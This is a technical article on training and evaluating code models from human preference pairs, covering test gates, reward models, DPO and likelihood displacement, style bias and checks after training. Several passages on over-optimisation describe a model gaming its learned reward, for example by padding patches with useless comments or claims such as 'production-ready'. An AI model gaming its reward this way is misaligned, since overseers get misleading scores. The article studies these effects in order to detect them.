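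Cognition goes further when it chooses models for its own use, relying on an overall verdict from people who know the code. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story that markets an Anthropic model, Cognition's Alberti describes models that did well on benchmarks and then failed in real work. Although Cognition built the FrontierCode eval, Alberti says, "We trust no eval." The company now has its most discerning developers use each new model for a day and decide whether they would keep its code.

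### Tests first, then rules, then comparisons

A developer can use tests to determine whether a patch works, a rubric to cover the rules that someone can state, and comparisons to cover what remains. The title of Spangher and colleagues' study of preferences makes the same division, into verifiable, articulable and tacit components.

The tests should act as a gate that a patch must pass before its other qualities count. To see why, take a request for a function that returns the last `n` lines of a log file, where `n` may be zero. The project has a helper, `read_lines`, that returns a file's lines as a list. One patch is neat:

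```python
def last_lines(path, n):
    """Return the last n lines of a file."""
    return read_lines(path)[-n:]
```

The other is clumsy and ignores the helper:

```python
def last_lines(path, n):
    f = open(path)
    a = f.read().splitlines()
    f.close()
    b = []
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if i >= len(a) - n:
            b.append(a[i])
    return b
```

The neat patch has a bug. In Python, `-0` is the same as `0`, so when `n` is zero the slice starts at the beginning and the function returns the whole file. The clumsy patch correctly returns an empty list.

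Suppose the developer treats correctness as one more axis, with the same weight as codebase fit:

| Axis | Weight | Neat patch | Clumsy patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Readability | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Codebase fit | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Scope | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **2.9** | **2.6** |

The neat but broken patch wins. A gate prevents this if its tests include a case where `n` is zero. The neat patch then fails and is removed, and the clumsy one goes forward with a score of 1.1 from the other three axes. That low score is also useful because it shows that the best available patch still needs work.

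FrontierCode's gate sets a failing patch's score to zero. This works for a rubric whose scores can't fall below zero, but a typical reward model can give a working patch a negative score, which would rank it below a broken one. With a reward model, it is safer to rank every passing patch above every failing one and use the scores only to order patches within each group.

A gate makes mistakes in the tests more harmful. A patch that wrongly fails a test loses all its credit, however good it is, whereas in a weighted sum it would lose only some points. Only tests that a developer has checked for excessive strictness should therefore act as gates. A gate can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, because if all its attempts at a task fail, they all receive the same reward. The best model at FrontierCode's launch averaged 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, so zeros were probably common there.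 For training, such tasks need easier versions or partial credit for passing some of the tests.

Rules come next. A short script can check most cases of "send all outgoing requests through `http_utils`", so that rule is a good candidate. A rule such as "don't add a setting for something the project can already configure" needs a language model or a person to check it. Like FrontierCode's maintainers, the developer should separate rules that block a merge when broken from those that only count against a patch. Otherwise, a minor style violation could eliminate the best-designed solution.

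These two steps leave far fewer pairs to compare. Eight patches for one task form 28 pairs, which would take a reviewer about 3.6 hours at the CodePrefBench rate. If three patches fail the tests and two more break a blocking rule, the remaining three form only three pairs, which would take about 23 minutes. For each pair, the reviewer gives an overall verdict and a short reason.

The reasons reviewers give show what the rubric lacks. If several reviewers reject patches for the same fault, the developer can write a rule against it and stop paying people to find it. Researchers have begun to automate this step, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites several attempts, including some that build rubrics from pairwise comparisons. A rule drawn from comparisons still needs testing on pairs that weren't used to write it, since it may fit only the patches it came from.

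Some reasons for preferring one patch to another will never make good rules. Reviewers may agree that one design is better but explain it differently each time, or a rule may need so many exceptions that nobody could apply it. Two sound rules can also conflict, as when reusing a helper means changing a file outside the task's scope. A maintainer can usually decide such a case by looking at the two patches, even if they couldn't have said beforehand which rule should take priority.

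## Training on the pairs, step by step

Once reviewers have judged the pairs, a developer can fit a reward model to their judgments and use its scores to train the code model, or skip the reward model and train the code model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Two routes from the same pairs

The reward-model route has three steps:

1. Take a copy of a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and add a layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the score.
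2. Train this copy on the pairs. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(score of preferred output − score of dispreferred output), which is small when the preferred output scores well above the other.
3. Have the code model write new patches, score them, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring patches more likely. Subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts from its starting point.

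The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores are reliable only for patches like those in its training data. Without the penalty, the code model could start writing strange patches that happen to score well, or keep repeating a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that a developer can pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their tests on summarization, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of generated text, DPO did at least as well as the method that uses both. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved code.

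DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it trains the code model only on the patches in the dataset. A reward model can also score patches the code model writes later in training.

### From the drift penalty to the DPO loss

The derivation needs these symbols:

- **x** is the input, meaning the task and any repository context.
- **y** is any output, **y⁺** the preferred one and **y⁻** the dispreferred one.
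- **π(y | x)** is the probability that the model in training gives to output y.
- **π_ref(y | x)** is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model.
- **r(x, y)** is the score of output y.
- **β** (beta) sets the strength of the drift penalty.

The reward-model route tries to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the outputs that the model writes:

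**r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]**

The logarithm, a natural one here and throughout, is positive when an output has become more likely than it was at the start. Its average is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model drifts. The best possible model for this goal has a known form:

**π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)**

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, if one patch scores 0.1 more than another, the ratio of their probabilities becomes about 2.7 times what it was in the starting model. Solving the equation for the score gives:

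**r(x, y) = β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)**

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains is the *margin*:

**margin = β × (log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])**

**loss = −log sigmoid(margin)**

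DPO uses the change in an output's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by β, as the output's score, so it needs no separate reward model.

### One update with beta at 0.1

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose an update raises the preferred patch's log-probability by 2 and lowers the other's by 8. (A real update would usually change them much less.) The margin is now 0.1 × (2 − (−8)) = 1.0, and the loss falls to 0.313.

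Now suppose the update lowers both log-probabilities instead, by 5 and by 15:

| | Change for preferred patch | Change for dispreferred patch | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| One rises, one falls | +2 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Both fall | −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

The last two rows have the same loss but describe very different models. When one patch's probability rises and the other's falls, the preferred patch becomes about seven times as likely as before, but when both fall, it becomes about 1/150 as likely.

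The margin also determines the pair's weight in the next update, which is proportional to sigmoid(−margin). That factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 once the margin reaches 1.0, and 0.73 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round with a margin of −1.0. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

The weighting is a drawback when labels are noisy. If one reviewer labels a pair backwards and others label many similar pairs correctly, the mislabeled pair will tend to have a negative margin, so training will give it more weight. *FocalPO* (2025) reduces the weight of misranked pairs instead. It cites evidence that DPO rarely corrects them, and reports better results than DPO on chat benchmarks.

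### When the preferred patch becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred outputs' probability *likelihood displacement*. Since probabilities add up to 1, other outputs must become more likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In the only training pair, the first output is preferred to the second. Training can bring the loss to zero by changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, so that only the third output, which nobody judged, becomes more likely.

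Displacement does no harm if the third output is as good as the preferred one, such as the same patch with a different variable name. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse outputs. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

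This happens because the two outputs are similar. The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. The update strengthens whatever distinguishes "No" from "Never", which need not include the negative meaning they share. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similar pairs as an important cause, and reports displacement on both training and test data.

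DPO can make preferred solutions less likely in code too. Yin and colleagues trained three small code models on 2,500 pairs and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of solution, including the preferred ones. All of these probabilities fell during DPO. Running SFT first didn't prevent this.

Two remedies are common. The first adds an SFT term, −α × log π(y⁺ | x), to the loss, where α sets the term's weight. With α = 1, this term falls by 2 when the preferred patch's log-probability rises by 2, and rises by 5 when that log-probability falls by 5, so the two updates in the table no longer count as equally good. The second removes the most similar pairs before training. Razin and colleagues measure similarity using the model's internal representations, because measures based on the words alone did not identify the harmful pairs. In their refusal experiment, filtering worked better than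 the SFT term.

For codebase fit, though, filtering out very similar pairs could remove the most useful data. When two patches differ only in one helper call, that call is the reason one was judged better. A developer who wants to keep such pairs may need to change how training uses them.

### How one verdict spreads over many tokens

A model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The log-probability of a patch is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In this invented pair, a reviewer prefers the first version because it uses the project's helper:

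```python
# preferred
def load_profile(user):
    data = fetch_json(profile_url(user))
    return data["profile"]

# dispreferred
def load_profile(user):
    data = requests.get(profile_url(user)).json()
    return data["profile"]
```

Apart from the labels, the two versions are identical up to `data =`, so those tokens contribute the same amount to both sums and cancel. The first tokens that training affects are `fetch_json` and `requests`, and this difference is the reviewer's reason for the preference. The last line is also identical, but it follows different code in each version, so training raises its probability after one call and lowers it after the other, and these two effects largely offset each other.

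When the two files are unrelated, almost none of their token log-probabilities cancel. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.0 requires the files' log-probabilities to move apart by 10. That takes an average shift of 1.25 per token if only four tokens in each file contribute, but only 0.025 if each file has 200 tokens and they all differ. The model can then reach the margin by becoming slightly more likely to produce everything in the first file, including its variable names and comment style, while hardly changing how often it calls the helper.

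*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) narrows the update further with a method called Target-DPO. The method raises the probability of the whole preferred version but lowers the probability of only those lines that are unique to the dispreferred version. In the example, it would lower the probability of the line with `requests.get`, while the probability of the shared lines would only be raised.

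Their pairs come from programming tasks, solutions and tests written by GPT-4o. Solutions that failed the tests went through up to five rounds of revision based on the error messages. The version that passed became the preferred output, and a randomly chosen earlier version became the dispreferred one. After filtering, 59,000 pairs remained. The table shows the average of nine benchmark scores, each the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

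| Model | Before | Plain DPO | Target-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B Instruct | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.8 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B Chat | 49.3 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 55.3 |

Plain DPO made two of the three models worse on average, and adding an SFT term did not bring them back to their starting level. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their best results from minimal revisions, which seems to conflict with this finding, but their revisions still changed much of each chat answer, whereas a debugging step may change one line of a long function. Close pairs isolate what makes one answer better, but plain DPO can make a model worse when the two answers are otherwise nearly identical.

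Most of Qwen2.5-Coder's improvement came from imitating the example code, whether or not that code worked. The model's average across four scores began at about 53. SFT on the preferred versions alone raised it to 63, and SFT on the faulty versions raised it to 61. The best version of Wu and colleagues' method, which includes an SFT term, reached 65, only about two points higher than SFT on the preferred versions.

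The experiment also doesn't test readability. Wu and colleagues threw out pairs that differed only in formatting, comments or variable names, which a readability reviewer might want to keep. The method should work for faults that are visible in the dispreferred patch, such as a wrong helper call or an unnecessary edit. If the fault is an omission, such as a missing docstring, the dispreferred patch may have no lines of its own to penalise.

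Other methods focus training on specific parts of the code in different ways, also to improve correctness. *Focused-DPO* (2025) concentrates on error-prone points, *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) splits programs into smaller blocks, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) treats each separately testable function as a step. For other kinds of quality, reviewers could show where to focus by highlighting the lines that decided their verdict. This would add little work and would also record part of the reason for the verdict, but none of these studies tried it.

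### When examples of good code are enough

If imitation produces so much of the improvement, a developer may not need the dispreferred outputs. In a 2026 journal article, Yin and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO on six code preferences. They expected SFT to suffice where a tool can confirm that a solution is good enough. They put correctness, security and freedom from code smells (patterns that a checker flags as signs of poor design) in this group.

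There may always be a solution that is more efficient, less complex or more concise than the preferred one. They expected DPO after SFT to help on these qualities by moving probability towards solutions better than those in the data, which would be benign likelihood displacement.

They trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on solutions to programming problems. Automatic tools ranked the solutions, for instance by counting processor instructions for efficiency and tokens for conciseness. The table averages the results across the six models. The security row shows the percentage of secure answers on a separate benchmark. The other rows show the percentage of 500 problems for which at least one of five attempts passed the tests and met the row's criterion.

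| Preference | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Security | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 |
| No code smells | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Efficiency | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Low complexity | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Conciseness | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 |

The results support the first expectation better than the second. On efficiency, adding DPO after SFT helped four of the six models, but only by one or two problems out of 500. On complexity, SFT alone did better for five of the six. The combination did better on average only on conciseness.

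DPO looks more useful if we count only solutions that passed the tests. Adding it raised the average share of these that were more efficient than the benchmark's own solution from 83.6% to 86.2%, and the share that were more concise from 92.6% to 96.0%. It seems to have improved the working solutions while making some models solve fewer problems, which is a reason to keep checking correctness during preference training. DPO also adds training time. For the correctness pairs, SFT alone took 122 minutes, while SFT and DPO together took 344.

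These pairs may have put DPO at a disadvantage. In the efficiency pairs, Yin and colleagues matched the fastest solution to a problem with the slowest, and the two could differ in almost every line. The verdicts also came from tools, so the study didn't test how DPO would do with a maintainer's judgement of readability or fit with the codebase.

### Working code and well-made code in five models

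In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) studied both correctness and broader quality in the same five models. Each model wrote its own training pairs. In the correctness pairs, the better solution passed its tests and the worse one failed. Separate quality pairs covered instruction following, readability, complexity and efficiency, style, and explanation. They tried DPO and BoNBoN, which combines SFT on the best of several outputs with training on pairs of the best and worst outputs.

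The abstract reports a 75% gain in quality for CodeLlama 7B with BoNBoN, but GPT-3.5's quality ratings rose only from 0.48 to 0.84 on a ten-point scale. The starting model also had no instruction tuning (SFT that teaches a model to follow requests), and the results for the instruction-tuned versions are more relevant to most developers. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Instruction-tuned model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after DPO | Quality before (of 10) | Quality after DPO |
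|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 56.1% | 5.42 | 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 7.59 | 7.58 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 39.0% | 37.2% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 72.0% | 73.2% | 6.19 | 6.20 |

Of the five models, only Llama clearly improved in quality, and it was the only general-purpose one. Sivapiran and Uddin nevertheless conclude that quality improves more consistently than correctness.

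The table also doesn't show that one model can gain in both correctness and quality. The correctness and quality pairs went into separate training runs, so the scores of 6.53 for quality and 56.1% on HumanEval came from different Llama models. A developer training on maintainers' verdicts would need both scores for the same model.

### Choices before a training run

**Starting model.** An instruction-tuned model is usually the safer start. On HumanEval, DPO raised the base Llama 3 8B from 37.2% to 53.0%, but the instruction-tuned version scored 61.0% before any further training. If the pairs come from other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the preferred outputs first, so that the reference model has already been trained on that kind of code. Sivapiran and Uddin suggest stopping if SFT makes results worse, because only a quarter of such cases fully recovered. But Llama's quality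 rating fell from 5.42 to 5.15 after SFT and then reached its best score with DPO, so a drop after SFT is a reason for caution but not always a reason to stop.

Wu and colleagues set **beta** to 0.1, while *SynthCoder* (2025), a recipe for code completion, used 0.9. To reach a margin of 1.0, the two log-probabilities have to move apart by 10 when beta is 0.1, but only by about 1.1 when it is 0.9. A low beta therefore allows more drift. It makes sense to try two or three values and compare them on held-out pairs and tests. The DPO loss can always fall a little further, so it doesn't show when to stop training. *SynthCoder* saved the model every 100 steps and kept only the best copy.

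**Source of the pairs.** *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared training a model on pairs it wrote itself with training it on pairs from another model. Both models tested did better on all four benchmark scores when trained on their own pairs, by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that a model's own patches contain the mistakes it makes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO gets no direct signal about an output that never appears in the pairs. Pairing the current model's patches with a reviewer's small corrections should keep most of the advantage of self-written pairs. If the model changes a lot during training, the developer should collect new pairs from it.

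**Filtering.** A developer should remove pairs with identical code or wrong labels, but can first try training on very similar pairs, either by adding an SFT term or by limiting the preference update to the lines that differ. During training, the developer can track the log-probability of the preferred outputs on held-out pairs. If it keeps falling and the model's new patches get worse, the most similar pairs should be removed first.

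DPO scores only the output tokens, but the model also has to read the input. With 30,000 tokens of repository context and two patches of 500 tokens each, a simple implementation reads the context once for each patch, so it processes 61,000 tokens per pair to score 1,000. The reference model has to do the same, but since it never changes, the developer can compute its probabilities once and store them. A more serious problem is that the training program may cut long inputs to fit and remove the helper function that explains why one patch was judged better. Removing some irrelevant files first can prevent this.

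### Where reinforcement learning on tests fits

Reinforcement learning on tests doesn't need pairs, because the tests score new patches throughout training. The model can find working solutions that nobody put in a dataset, and it gets feedback on its current mistakes instead of those of an earlier version. For correctness, these are advantages over DPO on a fixed set of pairs, but the tests can't rank two patches that both pass.

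The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes put this stage last, after SFT and preference pairs. SFT comes first so that the model writes outputs worth comparing. Putting the tests last may also restore some correctness if DPO has reduced it.

This last stage may undo what the pairs taught. If clumsy patches are an easier way to pass the tests, the reward does nothing to discourage them. A penalty for drifting from the model produced by the preference stage would limit this. The developer could also keep rejecting patches that fail the tests, but use a reward model to rank those that pass. None of the experiments on code in this section measured how much readability or codebase fit survives reinforcement learning on tests, so a developer who uses this order should measure both qualities before and after the final stage.

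## Checking what the model learned

The training loss falls whenever the model gets better at predicting which output in a pair was preferred, even if it relies on a shortcut, such as scoring patches with more comments higher because the preferred patches tend to have more of them. Paul and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model's training loss poorly predicts how well the model will work in use.

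*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measures how strong such a shortcut can be in pairs where a larger model wrote the preferred answer and a smaller one wrote the other. When the two were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the preferred answer was longer in 81.7% of pairs, so a model that only counted characters would rank about four in five correctly. Removing the length difference isn't enough, because some pairs from Olmo 2 models had little length bias but still gave poor results, and a simple classifier could tell the preferred answers from the others by formatting such as bold text.

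### Length and style bias

Researchers test whether a model rewards a feature for its own sake by editing an answer to add that feature and seeing whether the score rises. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite that version to tone the feature down. They compared the two rewrites so that traces of the rewriting would not affect the result.

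The researchers tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges, all from 2024 or 2025. The models favoured list formatting in 89.5% of cases and extra length in 60.1%. A high rate isn't always a fault, because people may like the feature too. On lists, the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, but on jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time. The average disagreement rate across all features was 39.4%.

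The training data explains some of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the exaggerated version lost. This lowered the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the problem remained.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a wordy version of the correct one. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several leading models did worse on the wordy version, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. The models' accuracy also fell, by an average of 22.6%, when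 a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model with this bias against uncertainty could penalise a patch whose author admits that an edge case is untested.

Those experiments used prose and maths. For code, Paul and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to fool a judge. Their 8-billion-parameter model ranked 72% to 75% of the pairs correctly, depending on the programming language, and their 32-billion-parameter model ranked 81% to 83% correctly. Skywork's general-purpose 8-billion-parameter model scored 57% to 58%, not far above guessing.

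### Correcting public rankings for style

People's own votes also reflect style. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, and a Bradley-Terry regression turns the votes into a ranking. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to that regression:

**P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(strength A − strength B + w × style difference)**

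For length, the style difference is (length A − length B) / (length A + length B), put on a common scale with the other features. The regression estimates the weight w from the votes, and each model's estimated strength then excludes differences in votes that length can explain. LMSYS did the same for headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, about eight times that of lists, the next largest. After correction for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

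These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emojis and emotional tone. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped applying style corrections to its search ranking in August 2025, after finding that style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added corrections for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. The changelog lists these corrections for text, vision, search and documents, but not for code.

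A developer can run the same regression on reviewers' votes, adding differences in length and number of comments. But as LMSYS points out, a longer answer may also contain more substance, so correcting for style could also remove some real quality.

### When the score rises and the code gets worse

*Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising the learned score after true quality has started to fall. Suppose the patches in the training data have between 0 and 10 comment lines, and within that range reviewers usually prefer more. The reward model learns to add 0.06 points per comment line. In this invented example, reviewers' real opinion peaks at 10 lines:

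| Comment lines | Learned score | Value to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 40 | 2.4 | −4.8 |

The score ranks the patches correctly between 0 and 10 lines, so held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal a fault. But reinforcement learning trains the code model toward whatever scores highest, which moves it to 20 lines and then 40.

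In a classic 2022 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judges. They had it label pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised outputs against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Using a stand-in let them measure "true" quality at every step, which would have been too expensive with people.

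Fixing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed both problems.

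Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers quality. This holds even if the developer knows the real quality of every answer in the set, because the trained model may write answers unlike any of them. Of the 30 published corrections they reviewed, none came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend measuring several features in the trained model's own outputs, alongside correctness.

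Developers can also optimize models for a public ranking. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then arranged to add the publicly released version and changed its rules.

### Six checks

Each of these checks compares the model with its state before preference training:

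1. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs, separately for each axis. The pairs should come from repositories that supplied no training data. Paul and colleagues also used later commits for testing than for training.
2. Repeat the measurement on pairs of similar length, and on pairs where the better patch is shorter.
3. If a language model compares the patches, show it each pair in both orders. A reward model that scores patches one at a time doesn't need this check.
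4. Add empty comments to a copy of each patch and see whether the score rises.
5. Have the model write new patches and run the tests on them.
6. Ask maintainers of a repository absent from training to choose between new patches from the old and new models, without saying which is which.

For a model trained with DPO, the developer can use the score from the DPO derivation (beta times the change in a patch's log-probability) in the first, second and fourth checks.

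The second check can reverse the impression that the first one gives. Suppose a model gets 75% of 200 readability pairs right:

| Held-out pairs | Number | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Better patch is longer | 140 | 126 (90%) |
| Better patch is shorter | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| All | 200 | 150 (75%) |

Always choosing the longer patch would be right on 70% of the pairs, and the model does worse than guessing on the pairs where that rule fails. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from Arena votes, using pairs in which people's choices conflict with what length or formatting would predict. That test leaves out code, so a developer needs to build a separate one for patches.

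For the fourth check, a script can turn this function:

```python
def load_profile(user):
    return fetch_json(profile_url(user))["profile"]
```

into this one:

```python
# Define the function
def load_profile(user):
    # Return the result
    return fetch_json(profile_url(user))["profile"]
```

A developer can add uninformative comments to copies of 100 patches and compare the scores. If the score rises for 80 of them, the model is rewarding comments whether or not they are useful. The developer can also remove comments that reviewers found useful. If the score doesn't fall, the model may have learned to ignore or penalise all comments, much as some newer reward models penalise all long answers. The developer can test explanations the same way, by adding a sentence such as "This is the standard, production-ready solution" to one copy.

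The last two checks are the best protection against over-optimisation because they use patches the trained model wrote. It helps to run them on copies of the model saved at several points in training. If the learned score keeps rising while reviewers' approval or the test pass rate falls, the developer should go back to an earlier copy. Simple counts can give an early warning. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. For code, the developer can also count comment lines and files changed.

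Maintainers should see the patches in random positions, since Arena's voters favoured the left. They should also be able to reject both patches.

### What 200 pairs can show

Suppose a reward model ranks 124 of 200 codebase-fit pairs correctly, or 62%. The usual 95% interval is:

**0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.62 ± 0.067**

The interval runs from about 55% to 69%. The model is very probably better than guessing, but if it scored 58% before training, we can't tell from this interval whether it improved. Halving the width requires four times as many pairs, and an interval of ±3 points requires about 1,000. Pairs from the same task or repository tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs.

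A developer can learn more from 200 pairs by testing both versions of the model on the same pairs and counting only those that exactly one version got right. In this example, the new version is right on eight more pairs. If the two versions differ on 40 pairs, the new one is right on 24 and the old one on 16, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. If they differ on only ten pairs, the split is nine to one, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 2% of the time. The gain is four points in both cases, but only the second is good evidence that the model improved.

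In published results for the Themis model, naming the criterion in the prompt raised accuracy on memory use from 91.0% to 92.0%, but the benchmark has only 289 memory pairs, so the gain is three pairs. The four-point gain on readability is about 60 pairs out of 1,499, which is much more convincing.

Testing many axes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If training changed nothing and the developer ran a separate test on each of six axes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%. It is safer to choose the most important axis in advance and repeat any surprising result on new pairs.

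### The same request in two repositories

A real improvement in blind review may not mean that the new patches fit the codebase better. Maintainers may prefer them because they are shorter or have clearer names, which would be welcome in any repository. To test for codebase fit specifically, a developer can give the model the same request in two repositories with opposite conventions and check whether its code follows the conventions of each.

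The easiest way to get a suitable pair is to copy one repository and reverse a single convention throughout. For example, functions might raise an error when a record is missing in one copy and return `None` in the other. The neighbouring code and the written guidelines must match the convention in each copy. Everything else stays the same, so only the convention can explain a difference in the model's output. The original repository should not be in the training data, because the model may remember its convention.

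Suppose the developer tries 40 requests in both copies, before and after training:

| Convention followed in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 14 | 15 |
| Only the copy that raises errors | 20 | 24 |
| Only the copy that returns `None` | 4 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 |

The model mostly learned to raise errors everywhere. Its success rose from 34 requests to 39 in the copy that raises errors but fell from 18 to 16 in the other copy, and the number of requests on which it followed both conventions hardly changed. Someone who tested only the copy that raises errors would see only the increase and might conclude that codebase fit had improved. Training for codebase fit should increase the number in the first row.

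The test also works on a reward model. The developer scores the same two patches in each copy, and their ranking should flip when the convention does. If the error-raising patch leads by 1.3 points in one copy and still leads by 1.0 in the other, the scores depend mainly on a general preference for raising errors. The Themis benchmark can't detect this, because it doesn't test the same patches under different conventions.

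### What public comparisons of code measure

On *BigCodeArena*, visitors ask for a program and vote between versions by two unnamed models. The site runs both programs and shows the results at the same time, so a faster model has no advantage. Visitors can test the programs and edit the code before voting. They can also vote separately on correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design. The site gathered more than 14,000 conversations in five months of 2025. The researchers based their ranking on 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run.

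Some language models predicted these votes more accurately when they could see the results of running the code. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted 56.7% correctly from the code alone and 62.3% when it also had screenshots and other results. For diagrams, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 71.8%. However, InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The gains suggest that many votes depend on what a program does or looks like, which a reviewer reading a patch may not see.

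The requests covered web design, games, diagrams, creative coding, scientific computing and problem solving. Most such programs are written from scratch, so there is no existing codebase to fit. Other arenas have had the same limitation. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* reproduces the instructions for WebDev Arena, which asked every model for a standalone React component. Its successor, Code Arena, has people compare web applications on functionality, usability and fidelity, according to TestingCatalog. In February 2026, Arena added a separate ranking for multi-file applications, which covers consistency between files. That is closer to codebase fit, but a model that writes all the files can choose its own conventions.

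Comparisons made during real work give a closer check on what the model learned. Copilot Arena collected developers' preferences while they were coding, and Carnegie Mellon University reported that the top models in Copilot Arena differed from those on fixed benchmarks. SWE-Arena's *SWE-Agent-Arena* shows voters the code changes made by two unnamed agents, though it stops any session after ten minutes.

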